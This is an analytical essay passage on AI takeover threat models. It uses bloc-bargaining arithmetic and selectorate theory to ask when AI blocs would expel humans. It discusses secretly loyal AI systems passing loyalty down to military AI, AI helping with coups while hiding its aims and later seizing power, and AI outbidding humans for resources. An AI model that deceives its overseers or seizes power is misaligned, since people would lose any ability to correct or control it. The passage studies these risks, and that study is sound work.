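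The two-bloc example gives the same result under the same formula. A war between A and B would destroy almost half the prize, but removing humans would destroy only about 0.7 percent. A could expect 49.8 percent of the original prize if it removed humans, compared with 48 percent if it left them alone. B would have no reason to intervene. It had protected humans because it feared being next, but A would now lose too much by attacking B.

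Polborn and Polborn think the fall of Lepidus fits this kind of case, with two strong, closely matched players and a much weaker third. But the peace between Octavian and Antony did not last, so the cost of war was not enough to protect Antony. B might likewise be wrong to expect that cost to deter A.

Humans would be safer if removing them left the winner worse off. Suppose that B and humans have beaten A. B could raise its share of the prize from 90.4 to 100 percent by expelling humans. If expelling them would destroy more than 9.6 percent of the prize, B would do better to let them stay, and would have reason to keep a promise to do so even without a court to enforce it. Humans could then safely help B beat A. They might get the same protection by producing something worth more to B than their share, or by insuring B against future losses.

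The danger to humans depends on whether the blocs would lose more by removing them than in a war with each other, and by how much. Humans would be in most danger if A and B could do each other enormous damage and humans could do very little to either. This is roughly the situation to expect with players holding 48, 47 and 5 points, unless the humans' 5 points included something the blocs depended on, such as control of power stations.

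### Growth that closes the gap between survival and expulsion

Even if A and B behaved as the 2008 model predicts, humans could lose their protection if either bloc grew. After C's expulsion in the three-bloc example, B has 32 points against 35 for A and humans combined. If B grew by 10 percent while the others did not grow, it would have 35.2 points and could expel both. In the two-bloc example, A would need to grow by a little over 8 percent to outweigh B and humans together.

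Humans could also lose their protection without either bloc overtaking the other. If A and B grew at the same rate and humans didn't grow, the absolute gap between the blocs would widen. In the three-bloc example, the 2-point gap between A and B would exceed the humans' 5 points once both blocs had grown more than 2.5-fold. In the two-bloc example, the 1-point gap would exceed the humans' 5 points after more than fivefold growth. If weight grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate *The Epoch Brief* gives for new additions of compute, humans would lose their protection after about one year in the three-bloc example and in less than two years in the two-bloc example.

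Forward-looking blocs would act before that happens. In the three-bloc example, A accepts humans as partners because they can restrain B. If A expects humans to become too weak to do so, it has a reason to keep C instead, since A, B and C can restrain one another however fast they all grow. A's share would be 31.6 percent instead of 44.8, but it would last. The three blocs could then expel humans immediately, even though humans were still strong enough to be useful.

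In the two-bloc example, B would have no third bloc to turn to. If A and B grew equally fast and humans did not grow, A would eventually outweigh B and humans combined, and both would be expelled. B would therefore have a reason to help humans grow, for instance with computing power or technology, unless it could use the same resources to overtake A.

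## Humans as supporters inside each AI bloc

The earlier calculations treat humans as a separate player with 5 points. But people might work inside an AI bloc as soldiers, engineers or officials, and part of the bloc's weight would then depend on them. In the three-bloc example, humans acting as a separate group cannot change which blocs win, but the people who run C's power stations might still decide who leads C, and that leader would have to keep them satisfied.

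*Selectorate theory* is about this kind of dependence. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed it to explain why some leaders serve most of the population while others enrich a few cronies. Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a talk on the theory, extends it to corporations, where shareholders vote on the leadership. The theory could also apply to an AI bloc that grew out of a company.

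### Who keeps a leader in power

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, describe a political system with two numbers. S is the size of the *selectorate*, the people who have a say in choosing the leader. W is the number of them whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Those supporters are the leader's winning coalition, which here means people inside one bloc, not an alliance between blocs. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and W is often about half of S. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members, and the winning coalition might be a handful of powerful ones.

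Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as bribes and government contracts, or with public goods, such as national security, which benefit everyone. Suppose a leader has $1,000, enough to buy a public good worth $20 to each person. With 10 supporters, the leader could instead pay each $100, which they would prefer. With 100 supporters, the leader could pay each only $10, so they would prefer the public good, and everyone else would benefit too.

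The size of the selectorate affects how loyal supporters are. A challenger can offer them more than the leader gives, but cannot credibly promise to keep them on after taking power. The challenger will then choose the W most devoted people from the whole selectorate of S people, so a supporter who defects has only a W/S chance of a lasting place. If S is 1,000, that chance is one in ten when W is 100 and one in a hundred when W is 10. Supporters who stay keep their places, because the leader has already chosen her coalition. The worse a defector's chances, the less the leader has to give supporters to keep them loyal.

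### What supporters and everyone else receive

Suppose the leader has a budget of R in each period and spends m of it. A supporter values the best mix of private and public goods that m can buy at v(m), and the public goods in that mix alone at u(m). People value the next period at a fraction δ of the present one. The leader survives if:

v(m) ≥ (1 − δ) × v(R) + δ × [(W/S) × v(m) + (1 − W/S) × u(m)]

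The left side is what a loyal supporter gets in each period. On the right, v(R) is the one-off reward for defecting, since a challenger can offer the whole budget once to gain power. The terms in square brackets are what a defector can expect in later periods, either a supporter's full rewards or only the public goods. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add a term for how much the supporter likes the leader, but this term can be small enough to ignore. The condition applies when W is no more than about half of S.

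Suppose R is 100,000 and δ is 1/2. A unit of private goods costs 1 and a unit of public goods costs 100. A person's benefit is the square root of the private goods they receive plus the square root of the public goods. The leader spends as little as the condition allows and keeps the rest.

| S | W | Private goods per supporter | Total spending on public goods | Kept by the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
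| 1,000 | 100 | 238 | 23,781 | 52,438 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2,518 | 2,518 | 72,299 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 25,024 | 250 | 74,725 |
| 20 | 10 | 4,297 | 4,297 | 52,734 |

With a selectorate of 1,000, cutting W from 100 to 10 raises each supporter's private reward more than tenfold and reduces spending on public goods by 89 percent. The 10 supporters together receive slightly more than the 100 did, so all of the leader's extra money comes from spending less on public goods.

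In the last row, the selectorate is only 20, so supporters are harder to replace. A defector has an even chance of a place in the challenger's coalition, and the leader has to pay each of the 10 supporters 71 percent more than with a selectorate of 1,000.

These amounts depend heavily on the assumptions. If δ were 0.9, a leader with 10 supporters and a selectorate of 1,000 would spend 1.2 percent of the budget instead of 28 percent, because patient supporters have more to lose by giving up a secure place. The direction of the changes holds more generally. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, leaders spend less in total when W falls or S rises, and they also shift spending towards private goods when W falls.

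### Tests of the theory

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues estimated W and S for many countries from data on political institutions. They found that countries with larger winning coalitions tended to have faster growth, more civil liberties and better public health. Their 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival* presents much of this evidence.

Clarke and Stone's *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) identifies a serious statistical mistake in the book *The Logic of Political Survival*. Democracies tend to have large coalitions, so a test has to separate the effect of W from the other effects of democracy. The book's analysis replaced the measure of democracy with only the part of it that W and S did not predict. Whatever W and democracy had in common then counted as an effect of W, as if the analysis had left democracy out.

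When Clarke and Stone restored the original measure, 33 of the 70 results they checked lost statistical significance or changed sign. For example, the book's estimate that the largest coalitions add almost 13.5 years of life expectancy was more than four times the corrected figure. The data were also crude, with only five possible values for W and three for S.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reply in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accept the criticism of their method but not the conclusion. In their new tests, W had a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction for 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than other aspects of democracy did. These results are a good answer to the charge that W merely stands in for democracy, if the data measure W well.

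Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, doubt that they do. They also argue that selectorate theory predicts the wrong results for many autocracies. It implies that Communist states should resemble North Korea, but narrow elites in China and Vietnam have presided over rapid growth, as elites in South Korea and Taiwan did earlier.

Gallagher and Hanson trace this failure to two omissions. The theory leaves out the threat of revolt by people outside the selectorate, which may lead a ruler to improve their lives while still repressing them. A later version includes revolts but treats schooling and free speech as a single package, so a ruler cannot provide one without the other. The theory also assumes that all members of the selectorate want the same things. But a small coalition might want economic development, so its membership can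 matter as much as its size.

Their related article, *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, questions whether the selectorate is a useful idea where no effective formal institutions govern the transfer of power. An AI bloc might well have no such institutions, and any values for its S and W would then be guesses.

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of measuring W because the experimenter sets the rules. Bausch (2014), in *An Experimental Test of Selectorate Theory*, found that leaders invested more in public goods under democratic rules than under autocratic ones. Citizens also did better on average under democratic rules, but leaders earned less.

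*Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* (2015) reports another experiment, in which leaders played a game against other groups, divided the winnings within their own group, and then stood for reselection. Leaders who needed many supporters relied heavily on public goods, while those who needed few were more likely to pay particular people. Both experiments support the link between W and public goods, but they cannot show what leaders would do if they needed no human support.

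### When AI does the supporters' work

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, explains how that might happen. Even dictators now rely on soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people might refuse an order. If AI systems could do all of this work and obeyed a single person, a refusal would no longer block the order, and strikes and civil disobedience might have little effect. The leader could later replace even the allies who had helped with the coup.

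Forethought does not expect AI systems to be this obedient by default, because developers will face pressure to make them follow the law. But a government might rush to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival, and train them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. Some might then carry out an illegal order. Rivalry between AI blocs would create the same pressure to rush. In the two-bloc example, that rivalry makes humans valuable as an outside ally, but it could also speed up their replacement inside A and B.

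A leader's need for supporters might also shrink without anyone noticing. Forethought describes a chief executive who orders a company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Those systems could pass the loyalty on until it reached the ones that run an army. The army would then obey him, though it would appear to answer to many officers.

Several other writers expect the loss of this dependence to hurt ordinary people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states serve human interests partly because they need human participation, and that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reports that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when they needed mass armies. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) warns that elites who no longer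 needed workers or soldiers would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education. Public goods fall in the same way when W drops from 100 to 10.

The historical evidence is limited because, as von Knebel acknowledges, modern democracy is young and offers few cases to study. Von Knebel also suggests that elites who no longer needed their citizens might still provide basic services to secure their rule, as the oil-rich Gulf states do. If so, spending on everyone else might not fall as far as the survival condition implies.

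People who kept their places would have less reason to object. In the illustration, supporters are much better off in a coalition of 10 than in one of 100, so the 10 might help automate the jobs of the other 90. Those 10 could be next, like the Politburo members who helped Stalin purge their colleagues. The last indispensable person would receive about a quarter of the budget, and might lose all of it once an AI could do the job.

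Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher whose views Qureshi reports, thinks that elections, laws and the threat of strikes could formally survive but stop having much effect. S would then stay large while W shrank. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that leaders like this combination best, citing universal suffrage with rigged elections as an example.

Few writers on AI use selectorate theory itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human power to override an AI, mentions it only as the formal theory closest to its own argument. Applying the theory to an AI bloc requires first deciding who counts as a supporter, which depends on whether a person or an AI leads the bloc.

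### A human leader with AI forces

Suppose a person leads B. An AI soldier that obeys every order needs no reward, so it is one of the leader's resources and not a member of the coalition. W includes only the people the leader still needs, such as engineers who can retrain the soldiers.

Those engineers would not be interchangeable, although the theory assumes that supporters are. Perhaps only a few people could change whom the AI systems obey, and the leader could not easily replace them, even from a selectorate of 1,000. They could therefore demand higher rewards, like the supporters in the illustration with a selectorate of 20. They would also be well placed to make the soldiers secretly loyal to themselves.

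However, AI guards could reduce the bargaining power even of people the leader needs. In the survival condition, she pays her supporters because a challenger could offer them the whole budget. If her guards could defeat any challenger, that offer would be worthless, and she could stay in power without paying for loyalty. An engineer could still refuse to work unless paid, but could no longer threaten to install a new leader.

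The engineers could also defect to a rival bloc. In the two-bloc example, people who controlled 3 of B's points could give A a majority by changing sides, so B's leader would have good reason to pay them well. In the three-bloc example, moving 3 points from one bloc to another would change nothing, because any two blocs would still have a majority and none could win alone. The division of power between the blocs therefore affects the bargaining power of people inside a bloc much as it affects that of a separate human group.

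*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) disputes the idea that AI would make authoritarian rulers secure. It argues that "machine loyalty" is not real loyalty, since AI systems may develop unpredictably and a ruler cannot jail them. Automation would also leave the ruler with more unemployed and resentful citizens. Von Knebel adds that autonomous weapons might become widely available outside governments. A ruler might then have to appease people outside the coalition, a possibility that Gallagher and Hanson think the theory neglects.

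A leader who distrusted the AI systems might keep some human officers as insurance. But the officers could help only if they noticed a problem in time and could still overpower the systems. Forethought warns that a coup could succeed with the help of AI systems that hid their real aims, and that those systems might later seize power themselves.

### An AI leadership with human dependants

If an AI leads the bloc, its selectorate might consist entirely of other AI systems. Humans would then receive only public goods, which might be of little use to them. The theory assumes that everyone wants the same public goods, but AI systems would mainly want things like electricity, chips and protection from other blocs. People might share the benefits of protection but lose farmland to a new data centre. An AI leader who depended on thousands of AI supporters could therefore spend generously on public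 goods and still neglect humans.

A leader might also have to spend more to keep AI supporters loyal than human ones. In the theory, a leader can keep supporters with small rewards because a challenger cannot promise them a lasting place. If AI supporters could inspect a challenger and confirm that it would keep them, a defector's chance of a lasting place would rise from W/S to 1, and the leader would have to spend the whole budget to survive. With 10 supporters in the illustration, each one's private reward would rise from 2,518 to 9,091. People who could not check a challenger's promises would still be afraid to defect, so an AI leader might prefer them as long as they could do the work.

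Humans with no say in the leadership might still supply something the AI needs. Mohseni shows that if several identical human groups can supply it, they undercut one another, so each gets only what it would have without a deal, no matter how much the AI depends on the supply. The groups could avoid this by controlling the supply jointly, but humanity would then have to act as one player.

In an example Mohseni computes, a small group that controls a scarce input stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI doesn't care about the group at all. For the rest of the population to stay better off, the AI must care about them a great deal, and must do so long before it is nearly independent. So even if a bloc paid its power station operators well, that would not be evidence that it would treat everyone else well.

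Even a united humanity might not have enough to offer. Suppose an AI could produce 90 percent as much without people as with them, and people needed 15 percent of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that did not care about people would then give them at most 10 percent through trade. By Mohseni's condition, people would also have to threaten damage worth more than 5 percent of what the AI could produce. As the AI's output grew, a fixed amount of damage would become a smaller percentage of it.

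Mohseni compares humans who are no longer needed to the horses and mules of the United States, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. An AI that did not need people might leave them alone, and Mohseni agrees that they would lose nothing if it could achieve its goals without taking what they had. But an AI that could always use more resources to pursue its goals would want theirs too, and it could make people poorer without a war by outbidding them for land and energy.
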